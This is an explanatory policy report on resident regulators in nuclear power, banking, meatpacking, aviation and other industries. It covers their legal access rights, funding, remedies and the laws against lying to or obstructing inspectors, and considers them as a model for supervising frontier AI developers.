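# Resident regulators inside private firms as a model for continuous AI oversight

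## What a resident regulator is

A resident inspector is a government employee who normally works on the premises of the firm they inspect. The United States has kept inspectors in slaughterhouses for more than a century and at nuclear power plants since the 1970s. It also has them at its largest banks, where they are called examiners. Other industries have close equivalents. Aircraft makers employ people to carry out safety checks on the government's behalf, federal inspectors with no power to give orders work at nuclear weapons sites, and some factories and nuclear plants have let in inspectors from a foreign government or an international agency. Some researchers now want governments to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI systems in a similar way, but it is unclear which parts of the arrangement would carry over.

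### Residents, visitors, auditors and data feeds

Most regulators don't station staff inside the firms they oversee. The most common alternative is periodic inspection, in which officials visit, check a set list of things and leave. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters and oversees national banks, works partly this way. According to the OCC's *Examinations Overview*, a national bank generally gets a full on-site review every 12 to 18 months. A lot can go wrong between reviews, and a bank that knows roughly when its examiners are coming can tidy up beforehand.

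In an outside audit, the firm chooses and pays its auditor, an accountant or consultant who tests a sample of the firm's records against a standard and signs an opinion. The auditor usually has no power to demand more than the contract provides.

Under self-reporting, the firm takes its own measurements. Nuclear plant operators send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a set of performance figures every three months, and the NRC posts them on its website. Automated feeds also rely on data from the firm but deliver it faster. US brokers report their trades electronically, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's own regulatory body, runs software over the reports to look for manipulation. The software can search more data than people could read, but only data that someone decided to collect in a standard form, so it would not pick up a disagreement between two engineers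 about a valve.

Resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) read the operators' logbooks, watch repairs and ask plant employees whether they have safety concerns. They supplement other methods of oversight. According to the NRC's 2012 web page *Reactor Inspection Basics*, specialists from the agency's regional offices also made 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant.

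### Presence, information and dedication

Although the word "resident" emphasizes the regulator's desk inside the firm, the desk may matter less than two things that usually come with it: a steady flow of information to the regulator, and a team that works only on that firm. A regulator can have some of these without the others, as has happened in banking.

Each of the largest national banks has its own team of OCC examiners. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes some teams as sitting inside the bank and others as sitting in OCC offices. In 2013 an international review panel advised the OCC to move its examiners out of the banks where practicable, warning that they could grow too familiar with middle managers. The OCC began to do so but reversed course in 2017, when the Comptroller said that moving the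 resident examiners was not practical. Examiners who moved out kept the same bank and the same legal powers. Dedicated supervision is the general term for assigning one firm a permanent team with wide access to its information, whether or not the team sits on the premises.

Such a team gets to know one firm's systems, habits and people better than a visitor can. Both sides also expect to deal with each other for years, which gives each some reason to behave well. The drawback is that a team that looks at one bank can miss a danger that builds up across several, a common complaint about supervisors after the 2008 financial crisis. The OCC also employs specialists who work across many large banks.

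Large-bank examiners talk to managers and track new risks throughout the year. They also carry out targeted examinations, each covering a single product or risk. According to the GAO, these examinations together satisfy the legal requirement for a full on-site review every 12 months.

In the meat trade, "continuous inspection" has a stricter meaning: inspection that the law requires for production to run. AgGateway's *continuous inspection*, a farm-industry glossary entry, describes two forms. A slaughterhouse may not kill an animal for human food unless an inspector is present to examine the animal beforehand and the carcass afterwards. A plant that only processes meat needs a visit from an inspector just once a day, so it has continuous inspection in the legal sense without having a resident inspector.

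Being on site matters most when inspectors need to check something physical. When the NRC cut back its inspection programme in March 2026, it kept two residents at every operating plant. It will conduct other inspections remotely wherever documents and interviews are enough, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

### What a supervisor may do with the information

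In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision by two elements, information gathering and discretionary authority, because knowing a lot about a firm is of limited use to a regulator who cannot act on it. Supervisors can read non-public internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without opening a formal investigation. They then use their own judgement to decide whether to intervene and how forcefully. They might offer informal advice, require a change of practice, delay a product or begin formal enforcement.

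This is different from writing rules. *Supervising large, complex financial institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) reserves "regulation" for making the rules and "supervision" for finding out whether a firm is behaving unsafely and making sure it stops.

The two elements depend on each other. An official with the right to ask for almost anything has to use discretion in choosing what to ask for. And a firm has more reason to answer fully if the official could cause it trouble.

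Discretion also draws most of the objections. Wills concedes that supervisors can act arbitrarily, defer too much to an industry that pays better than government does, or delay useful innovation by being overzealous. Firms may find it hard to know what compliance requires, and a regulator that holds company secrets is a target for hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can achieve the regulatory aim, where that aim outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. This standard is demanding, and its first condition looks especially hard to establish because it depends on how untried regimes would perform.

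Agencies have not settled on how much judgement to allow. The NRC introduced its current oversight process in 2000 because of concerns that the old one was inconsistent and too subjective. Bank supervision has recently leaned towards more judgement. Comptroller Jonathan Gould (2026) told the Senate that the OCC was returning to "examiner judgment, not arbitrary checklists", though it was also codifying changes to one of the examiners' main written warnings.

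### Six regimes side by side

Resident inspection of nuclear plants began as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and the NRC launched the full programme in 1978. By late 2022 the programme had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each power plant and others at fuel factories and construction sites.

The OCC assigns full-time examiners to the largest and most complex banks because of their vast and sometimes global operations, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), its handbook for examiners. In March 2018 the GAO counted about 720 examiners for 20 banks, an average of 36 per bank.

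Slaughterhouse inspectors work for the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. Under FSIS guidance from 2008, a department of a plant that needs inspection may operate only while an FSIS employee supervises it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on designees, which are private individuals or company units authorized to carry out certification checks on its behalf. At a large aircraft maker, most of the people doing this work are the maker's own employees, and FAA staff oversee them.

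Private contractors run the main US nuclear weapons sites for the Department of Energy. A separate federal body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, keeps resident inspectors at several of them to advise on safety.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, a task known as safeguards. At a few large plants, its inspectors are present almost all the time. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories. They checked what left through the gates but had no general access to the inside, an arrangement called portal monitoring.

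| Regime | Who employs the inspector | Who pays | What the inspector sees | What the inspector can stop | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | NRC | Mostly plant operators, through fees | Control rooms, logbooks, equipment, repairs | Nothing alone; the NRC can order a shutdown | Quarterly inspection reports |
| Largest US national banks | OCC | Banks, through assessments | Internal records, risk controls, managers | Nothing alone; the OCC can issue cease-and-desist orders | Formal enforcement actions; most other findings stay confidential |
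| US slaughterhouses | FSIS | Taxpayers for the first eight hours of a shift, then the plant | Every animal and carcass | A carcass, or the line itself | Enforcement reports and inspection data |
| US aircraft makers | Usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer | Designs, tests and parts within the designee's remit | An approval, by refusing to sign; the FAA can ground aircraft | Certificates and safety directives |
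| US nuclear weapons sites | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Taxpayers | Operations, documents and work on site | Nothing | Site reports and formal recommendations |
| Plants with foreign or international inspectors | IAEA or a foreign government | Member states or treaty parties | Nuclear material and its records, or what leaves by the gate | Nothing; governments decide what follows | For the IAEA, mostly conclusions about whole countries |

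A resident regulator seldom has both wide access and the power to stop operations. A slaughterhouse inspector checks a narrow set of things but can act on the spot. Under the federal rule, as published on FindLaw, the inspector in charge may require the plant to slow its line. A bank examiner can look into almost any part of the business, but the agency imposes the harshest measures.

Several of these firms pay for their own inspection. The ICBA (2023), a trade association for community banks, reported that assessments on banks supplied 95% of the OCC's revenue in 2023. Slaughterhouses, however, get up to eight consecutive hours of free inspection per shift under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). The NRC charges plant operators both service fees and annual fees. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, senators asked the NRC for figures on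 both kinds of fee and questioned whether it had properly weighed the combined effect of its recent reforms on independent oversight.

Regulators differ even more in what they publish. Anyone can read the NRC's quarterly reports on a plant, while much of what bank supervisors do is confidential, as New York Fed economists note on Liberty Street Economics. Confidentiality encourages banks to be candid, but it means outsiders can judge bank supervision mainly by its public penalties and its failures.

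### When a resident is worth the cost

All of this takes a lot of staff time. Before the changes of March 2026, baseline inspection, the core programme that every nuclear plant gets, took about 2,000 hours per site each year by the NRC's count. The NRC (2026) estimates that the changes should reduce those hours by 38%.

The usual case for spending so much on resident regulators begins with high stakes. A reactor accident or a bank collapse can cost people who never dealt with the firm far more than the inspectors' salaries. Complexity strengthens the case, because a visiting inspector may spend much of the visit learning how the firm works. Fast change strengthens it too. A regulator can approve a product once and audit it occasionally if it changes little after launch, but a bank can go from sound to failing within days, between scheduled examinations. A firm can also learn to meet predictable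 reporting requirements while ignoring their purpose, which is harder when an official may ask about anything.

Finally, resident regulators are practical only if there are few enough firms. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) counted 55 operating plants with 94 reactors in January. The OCC supervised more than 1,300 institutions at the time of the GAO's audit and could not have given each one 36 examiners. The OCC's annual report (2008) described resident teams for its large and midsize banks and a national network of field offices for the community banks.

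These conditions do not necessarily explain why residence exists where it does, since a regime can exist without good reasons. Nuclear accidents frighten the public out of proportion to their frequency, and politicians may have responded to that fear more than to any weighing of costs and benefits. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot have prompted the NRC's programme, however, because the programme had already begun. The OCC's choice to keep examiners inside banks also seems not to have been carefully weighed. The GAO found that the agency's risk committee never formally analysed the decision, even though it could affect the risk of regulatory capture, a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees.

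These conditions are better treated as reasons to consider a resident regulator than as a test that settles the matter. Some accounts cover only nuclear power and finance, which meet all of the conditions. But the United States also keeps inspectors in many hundreds of slaughterhouses, an industry that is neither especially complex nor quick to change. The reason may be that the evidence disappears. Nobody can examine a live animal after its slaughter, so the inspector has to be there at the time. Aircraft manufacturing, by contrast, has high stakes, great complexity and very few large firms, yet the government handed much of the checking to the firms' own employees.

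In theory, a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, meets most of the conditions for dedicated supervision. There are only a few such companies, and Wills names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They train a model using very large amounts of data and computing power, test it, and often use it internally before selling it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise in such models unexpectedly. A test of the finished product comes too late to catch a theft of the model during training, or harm it does while the company's own staff are using it, perhaps to help build its successor. Wills argues that supervisors could learn of new capabilities before the public did and could watch how developers use their own AI tools. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan,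 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Dedicated supervision would fit a law of that kind because the team is assigned to a company, and its assignment outlasts any one product.

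## How a licence, charter or grant of inspection gives the regulator a right to stay

Most American companies can turn away a government inspector who has no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor who had refused to let in a workplace-safety inspector without one. That rule is workable for a regulator whose staff visit once a year, but getting a warrant every day would be impractical for a resident inspector.

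Resident regimes secure access by tying it to permission to operate. The law forbids certain activities, such as running a reactor or slaughtering cattle for sale, without the government's approval. That approval may be a licence, a bank charter or, for a meat or poultry plant, a grant of inspection. The holder must admit inspectors, and a firm that refuses risks losing its approval and often its whole business.

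The courts also let officials inspect some closely regulated industries without a warrant. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. A regulator could not be sure that the courts would add a newly licensed industry to the list.

Without a licence, inspectors need another basis for access. Inspectors at nuclear weapons sites rely on a statute addressed to a government department, and foreign inspectors rely on treaties. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside AI companies, with access like an employee's, depend mostly on the companies' promises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites nuclear plants, banks and meat production as precedents. Firms in those industries have a legal duty to admit inspectors, whereas the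 chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have made public commitments to admit evaluators.

### An office inside the plant

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own nuclear plants under government licences. Section 161(o) lets the NRC "provide for such inspections" of licensed activities as the Act's purposes require. Section 161(c) lets it demand testimony and documents by subpoena.

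Neither provision mentions a resident inspector. The details come from the NRC's own rules. These bind plants because a section of the Act, reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, makes commercial reactor licences subject to any conditions the agency sets by regulation.

The main rule is section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.70). In the version on FindLaw, a plant must, on request, give inspectors exclusive use of a rent-free office with heating, lighting and cleaning. The suggested size for a site with one reactor is 250 square feet, enough for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting colleagues. Plant staff must not be able to see or hear what goes on inside, which presumably matters to an employee who wants to report a problem. The NRC supplies its own furniture and communications equipment.

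Residents also get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", though they must show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. Both sides can check this by comparing the inspector's access with an employee's. If a maintenance worker can walk into a room, the inspector should be able to as well.

At power reactors, employees and contractors may not tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Everyone knows that the plant has resident inspectors, but a repair crew should not know that one is on the way. *§ 76.121 Inspections*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), sets a similar NRC office rule for certain uranium enrichment plants.

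Regulators had the right to enter nuclear plants well before they stationed inspectors there. By 1977 the NRC had five regional offices, and its inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at plants. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives*, Volgenau (1977), the agency's head of inspection, warned that this approach required considerable confidence in the plants' own records. Volgenau asked for 125 more staff and $6 million for the first year, and promised that the division of responsibility for safety inside the agency would not change. A regulator that already has a broad right of entry may therefore need mainly money and staff to make its inspectors resident.

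The office requirement was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. In September the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists cuts to routine reporting and record-keeping, but no change to inspectors' access. If plants do report less, resident inspectors' own observations will matter more.

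### All the affairs of the bank

The equivalent right over national banks goes back to an act of 1864. The Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* reproduces the current text (12 USC 481). An examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath.

The law on national banks requires the Comptroller, who heads the OCC, to have every bank examined as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. Until 1980 it called for two examinations a year, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code. The law has no equivalent of the nuclear plant's office, but its present wording sets no upper limit on examinations, so the OCC can keep a team at a large bank all year, in effect conducting one continuous examination.

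A separate provision, 12 USC 1820(d), requires the yearly on-site examination. The interval extends to 18 months for a bank with less than $3 billion in assets that is well capitalized and well managed and meets some other conditions. The yearly minimum guarantees some physical presence but falls far short of requiring resident examiners.

Lawyers call the OCC's rights over national banks visitorial powers, after the old right of a sovereign to "visit" the corporations it had created and check on their conduct. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defined them to cover examining a bank, inspecting its books, supervising the activities that federal banking law allows, and enforcing the laws that apply to those activities.

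These powers also protect banks, because 12 USC 484 keeps most other inspectors out. Apart from the courts and Congress, nobody may exercise visitorial powers over a national bank "except as authorized by Federal law". As a narrow exception, state auditors may review a bank's records to check compliance with unclaimed property laws. They may do so only at reasonable times and, unlike the OCC's examiners, must give notice and have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

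The limit has caused long fights between states and the OCC. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New York's attorney general could sue national banks to enforce the state's fair-lending law but could not, as a supervisor can, demand their records on the office's own authority. The arrangement is something of a trade for a national bank, which opens its books completely to one regulator and is spared inspection by fifty others.

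A large banking group still answers to several federal agencies. The Federal Reserve examines the state-chartered banks that have joined its system, under 12 USC 325 and the same yearly minimum, according to a regulation on BankersOnline, a compliance website. Its regional Reserve Banks can order special examinations of any member bank, including national banks. The Federal Reserve may also inspect any bank holding company (a company that controls a bank) "and each of its subsidiaries". Under the rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, it must rely as far as possible on other supervisors' existing reports.

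### Slaughterhouses and aircraft makers

Meat law puts the duty to inspect on the government as well as on the firm. Under 21 USC 603, inspectors must examine cattle, pigs and other covered animals before the animals enter a slaughterhouse. Section 604 requires inspectors to examine the carcasses after slaughter, and section 605 extends this to carcasses and meat that a plant brings in. Section 606 covers processed products and gives inspectors access to every part of the plant "at all times, by day or night", whether or not the plant is running. For poultry, 21 USC 455 requires inspectors to examine each bird's carcass.

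Meat cannot lawfully be sold across state lines unless it has passed inspection, so a slaughterhouse without an inspector cannot make those sales. A reactor or a bank does not depend on its inspectors in this way. A bank, for example, can keep lending while it argues with its examiners.

Aircraft law is closer to the nuclear model, but less detailed. A company that mass-produces an approved design normally holds a production certificate from the FAA. Under 14 CFR 21.140, the holder must let the FAA inspect its quality system, facilities, technical data and aircraft, and watch any tests needed to check compliance. The duty also covers suppliers' factories. The FAA can visit when it likes, but the rule does not provide for inspectors to stay. It does not require the holder to give them an office, or forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

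### When a firm refuses

Taking away a firm's permission is the most severe remedy, and how believable the threat is depends on who else would suffer.

The threat of enforcement is fairly believable at nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revoke a licence when the holder breaks the agency's rules, and to fine the holder for each day a violation continues. The NRC can also suspend operations at once if safety requires it. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. The owner lost a great deal of money, but the region still had electricity. Such orders are rare. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, reports that the NRC issued 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, down from 73 the year before, and these include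 actions against individuals and firms without a licence.

In banking, the penalties in section 481 are harsh, but oddly they deal mainly with refusals by a bank's affiliates, the other companies in the same group. If an affiliate will not admit examiners or answer their questions, the bank can forfeit all its "rights, privileges, and franchises". It also faces a daily fine, and Congress raised the maximum from $100 to $5,000 in 1989. Agencies have since adjusted it for inflation. At the 1989 rate, a full year of refusal would cost about $1.8 million, a trivial sum for one of the largest banks. Forfeiture has the opposite problem of being too severe. The bank's lawyers know that closing a very large bank over a dispute about documents could do more damage than anything in the documents.

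Another provision of the same section lets the Comptroller publish an examination report if a bank has not acted on the recommendations within 120 days. The bank gets 90 days' warning of publication. Publishing would take little effort and would be very embarrassing for the bank. But a damning report might also lead depositors to pull out their money, so the regulator has reason not to publish one about a weak bank.

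Regulators of large banks therefore rely on measures between the two extremes. They can go to court to enforce a subpoena, order a bank to change a practice, remove individual managers, or limit a bank's growth. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from expanding its total assets because of failures in how the bank managed risk, not because it had refused access. The Federal Reserve could keep the limit in place until 2025 because the bank stayed open and its customers kept their accounts.

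The FAA has had to think the same way about Boeing, one of two companies that make most of the world's large passenger jets. It can suspend or revoke a production certificate, but after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, it let production continue and stopped Boeing from increasing the rate.

FSIS, the meat and poultry inspectorate, has the simplest remedy. It can withdraw its inspectors or suspend inspection at a plant, and under its rules it can do so without prior notice if someone there threatens or interferes with an inspector. It doesn't have to prove anything in court first, and the plant cannot slaughter until the inspectors return. Even the largest meat companies spread their production over many plants, so FSIS can stop one plant without causing a shortage. The threat would be much weaker against a whole company that supplied a large share of the country's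 beef.

This evidence suggests that a remedy is most credible when it hurts the firm without hurting the people who depend on it. If the only remedies were a small fine and total closure, the regulator of a very important firm would have little leverage over it.

### Who pays

The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, through fees on licence holders and applicants. Its service fees (part 170 of its rules) cover work for a particular firm, including nearly all of a resident inspector's working hours. Its annual fees (part 171) spread most of the remaining cost across licence holders. The NRC has planned fixed caps on its service fees to carry out a 2025 executive order. Billing by the hour gives plant owners a reason to want fewer inspection hours, even if they value the inspections.

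Bank assessments go further in separating the regulator from public money. Under section 481 they do not count as government funds, so the OCC does not depend on Congress for a yearly budget. It can set salaries outside the normal civil-service scales, but must try to keep them comparable with those at other banking agencies. By law, even the salaries of examiners assigned to the Washington office count as examination expenses. The drawback is that the OCC loses a bank's assessments if the bank swaps its national charter for a state one.

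Slaughterhouses get eight free hours of inspection per shift and pay hourly rates set by FSIS for inspection during overtime and on public holidays. These charges are hardest on small plants, which have fewer animals to spread them over. In 2021, FSIS began charging small plants 30% less and very small plants 75% less.

Public funding leaves the regulator vulnerable to budget cuts, and under continuous inspection the industry is vulnerable too. In 2013, automatic spending cuts threatened to send inspectors home without pay, which would have shut plants that had done nothing wrong. Congress provided $55 million to prevent this. Funding inspection through fees avoids this danger, but it means the firm pays its own inspector.

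### A right over a site or over a company

The NRC's right of access is tied to a licensed plant. It covers the records, premises and activities "related to the license", which gives the NRC broad access at the plant and much less elsewhere. A company with six nuclear plants has residents at all six but none at its head office, even though the head office may decide how much each plant spends on maintenance. Grants of inspection are also tied to individual plants. Tying access to a plant works well when the danger stays in one place, as it does with a reactor.

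The right to examine a bank attaches to the legal entity and follows the bank's affairs wherever they go, because risks can move from one set of books to another in an afternoon. Congress extended this right to affiliates in 1933, after a decade in which banks had run much of their securities business through separate companies. Examiners may look into an affiliate as far as necessary to understand its dealings with the bank. For holding companies, control of a bank triggers oversight. Under the U.S. Code, a company that becomes a bank holding company must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days, regardless of what buildings it owns.

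The law can extend the right abroad. Before a foreign bank's American branch or subsidiary bank can obtain deposit insurance, the foreign parent must agree in writing to let US examiners inspect the branch's or subsidiary's affiliates, as far as the insurer considers necessary. American officials could not enter an office in Frankfurt without permission, but they can make access a condition of insurance that the parent wants.

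An inspection right tied to a company may not cover work that the company hands to a contractor it does not own. Banks did this with data processing, and Congress passed a separate law in 1962 so that examiners could inspect that work at the outside company. A frontier AI developer that trains its models in rented data centres would raise the same problem, because a licence tied to the developer would not by itself let inspectors into the landlord's premises. Tying the licence to one building instead would leave the work uncovered as soon as the developer moved it to another.

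## What firms must tell an on-site regulator, and the penalties for lying or obstructing

Even an inspector with access to every room learns most things from the people who work there. Employees explain records, choose which files to hand over, and may know about problems the inspector hasn't thought to ask about. US law therefore supplements access with four duties: not to lie to the government, to give complete information, not to obstruct an examination, and not to threaten or impede inspectors. The ban on lying applies in every industry, but the details of the other duties vary widely.

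### Lies and half-truths

Lying to a federal regulator is a crime under 18 USC 1001. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, prosecutors must prove that someone knowingly and willfully made a material false statement about a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision, whether or not it did. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

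The law suits resident inspection because it covers a remark in a corridor as well as a signed report. It applies even if the speaker is not under oath and has no legal duty to answer. One witness, such as the inspector, can be enough to prove that the statement was false. Prosecutors have used the law against engineers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The law generally would not cover a lie to a private evaluator at an AI company, who has to rely on a contract instead.

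Banks face harsher laws on written records. The U.S. Code's *Bank entries, reports and transactions* (18 USC 1005) punishes false entries made in a bank's books to deceive an examiner with up to 30 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Until 1989 the limits were five years and $5,000. A similar law, 18 USC 1007, covers false statements meant to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

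True but misleading statements are harder to punish than false ones. Patrick Thompson took three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. When the FDIC's loan servicer asked him to repay the money with interest, he said he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a law against "false" statements to the FDIC does not cover misleading ones that are true. The opinion gives the example of a doctor who truthfully reports having done a hundred operations but leaves out that 99 of the patients died.

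That case concerned a different law, 18 USC 1014. Section 1001 is broader, since it also covers fraudulent statements and some kinds of concealment. But courts already accept literal truth as a defence under section 1001, although they read that defence narrowly. The law firm Cadwalader thinks the ruling could affect similar laws. The ruling also gives inspectors a reason to ask precise questions. Thompson conceded that the same answer would have been false if someone had asked, "did you borrow $269,000?"

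### Silence and the duty to volunteer

Suppose a pump at a nuclear plant passes a test on Monday and fails one on Tuesday. An engineer could lie to the inspector by saying the pump has never failed, tell a half-truth by mentioning only Monday's test, or, if the inspector never asks about the pump, say nothing. Under section 1001, silence is a crime only if a statute, regulation or government form required the person to disclose the fact.

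At nuclear plants, the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), 10 CFR 50.9, creates such a duty. Any information a plant gives the NRC, and any records the NRC requires it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. The half-truth about the pump would probably break the rule if the failure mattered to safety. The rule doesn't mention intent, so even an honest mistake can violate it.

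Plants must also tell the NRC, without being asked, about any information they identify as having significant implications for public health, safety or security. They have two working days to do so, unless another rule already requires a report. A plant breaks this requirement only if it has recognized that the information is significant. This protects plants that honestly overlook something, but it also rewards those that avoid looking closely. Other NRC rules reduce the problem by requiring plants to find the causes of serious failures. The eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information* has the same wording for companies with licences for certain radioactive materials.

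National banks seem to have no equally general duty to volunteer information. They must report many specific things, including suspected crimes, but a bank that finds a weakness in its own controls can often wait for an examiner to ask about it.

### Obstruction and threats

The law on obstruction partly fills this gap. The U.S. Code's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023) (18 USC 1517), which Congress added in 1990, makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct, or try to obstruct, a federal agency's examination of a bank. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the agency had authority to conduct the examination and that the person acted corruptly. They don't have to prove that anyone made a false statement, so the law can apply to someone who deliberately hides a document.

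Section 1517 does not define "corruptly". A definition in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, written for another obstruction law, requires an improper purpose and includes misleading statements and withholding documents. Carelessness would not be enough under that definition. 18 USC 1516 protects federal auditors from obstruction when they are auditing anyone who receives more than $100,000 a year from the government under a contract or grant, which could include an AI developer with a large federal contract. Prosecutors can also charge a conspiracy to defraud the government, as they did with Boeing.

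Inspectors in slaughterhouses have more to fear from intimidation, because they often work within arm's reach of people whose production they can halt. The federal meat and poultry acts (21 USC 675 and 461) make it a crime to forcibly assault, resist, impede, intimidate or interfere with an inspector during official duties or because of them. Prosecutors must prove force and the connection to the inspector's work, but they don't have to prove deception. The maximum sentence is three years, or more if the attacker uses a deadly weapon.

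### What Carrie Tolstedt left out

Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's retail bank from about 2007 to 2016. Under pressure to meet sales goals, employees there opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorized or did not need. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Carrie L. Tolstedt* (2023), Tolstedt knew by 2004 that the bank was firing people for such misconduct every year. By April 2015 she knew that 1,000 to 1,200 people, if not more, were usually fired for it or quit while under investigation each year.

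Tolstedt also knew that the bank's monitoring team pursued only the most extreme cases. As of July 2014, it investigated between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000 of the employees whose activity had raised a red flag.

In May 2015, Tolstedt helped prepare a memo for the risk committee of Wells Fargo's board, knowing that it would also go to OCC examiners. Two weeks earlier, Los Angeles had sued the bank over its sales practices, according to American Banker's *Deal to put ex-Wells Fargo executive behind bars sends tough message*. The memo left out the number of departures and the tiny share of suspicious cases that the bank investigated. The plea agreement does not identify any false sentence in the memo, but Tolstedt admitted trying to make the problem look smaller than it was.

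Outsiders did much to expose the misconduct. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on it in 2013. The Los Angeles lawsuit, five formal warnings from the OCC in June 2015, and reviews by outside consultants followed, according to an OCC document about the bank's former chief executive, reproduced by BankersOnline. *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017), from the television station 6abc, recounts that the scandal became national news in September 2016, when regulators imposed a $185 million penalty.

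The bank's own directors had not been told either. Their risk committee learned that the bank had fired more than 5,000 people only when the bank settled that first enforcement action, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The independent directors then commissioned an investigation, which drew on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that Tolstedt and her risk officer had kept the firing numbers from the board, according to MarketWatch's *10 shocking passages from the Wells Fargo report on aggressive sales practices*.

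Tolstedt agreed in March 2023 to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination, in a deal that capped the prison term at 16 months. Prosecutors asked for 12 months, according to Morrow's *Former Wells Fargo executive avoids prison time*. In September, Judge Josephine Staton imposed three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, plus a $100,000 fine and 120 hours of community service, Prentice and Stempel reported for Reuters. The US Probation Office had recommended probation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Avoids Prison Over Accounts Scandal* (2023).

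Tolstedt was the only Wells Fargo executive to face criminal charges over the scandal. American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal* reported that the judge thought prosecutors had singled her out. According to Banking Dive, the judge also thought that holding more people accountable would better deter others.

The civil penalties were much heavier. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination* records that Tolstedt agreed to pay the OCC $17 million and never to work in banking again. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) ruled that the retail bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, had also failed to give examiners accurate and complete information in 2015. It treated this as an unsafe or unsound practice, a civil charge that does not require proof of corrupt intent. Anderson's petition reached a federal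 appeals court the next day.

Because Tolstedt pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether leaving facts out of a memo is enough to obstruct an examination. The sentence came more than eight years after the memo, too late to help the examiners, so the law must be useful mainly as a deterrent. Probation for the only person charged seems unlikely to deter many people, though the $17 million probably deters more.

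### Chosen documents and spoken answers

The OCC's examiners had the legal power to ask for the firing numbers. According to an examiner's memo quoted in the OCC's *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review*, an earlier review of how the bank handled complaints had consisted mostly of documenting changes that managers planned to make. The examiners did this by meeting the managers and asking clarifying questions, an approach that can go wrong even if no one lies.

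Firms can also mislead examiners by choosing which documents to show them. K&L Gates' *Obstructing Bank Examinations Is a Costly Crime* (2018) describes an American bank that capped the number of transactions its staff would check for money laundering, so that its monitoring programme would appear to work, and hid the cap from the OCC. The bank agreed to pay more than $610 million. In another case, OCC lawyers alleged that managers had colluded to withhold a consultant's report from examiners. The manager facing the charge denied that there had been any misconduct, according to the OCC (2021).

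Spoken answers are even harder to check. In the Thompson case, notes taken by FDIC contractors were the only record of one of the two calls. A resident inspector has many such conversations every week, and recording them all would make employees more guarded. An inspector can usually check a manager's summary better by looking at the underlying data or asking someone more junior.

### Protecting the people who talk to inspectors

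Junior employees will answer frankly only if they think it is safe. Under 42 USC 5851, nuclear employers may not punish workers for raising safety concerns with their managers or the NRC. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay.

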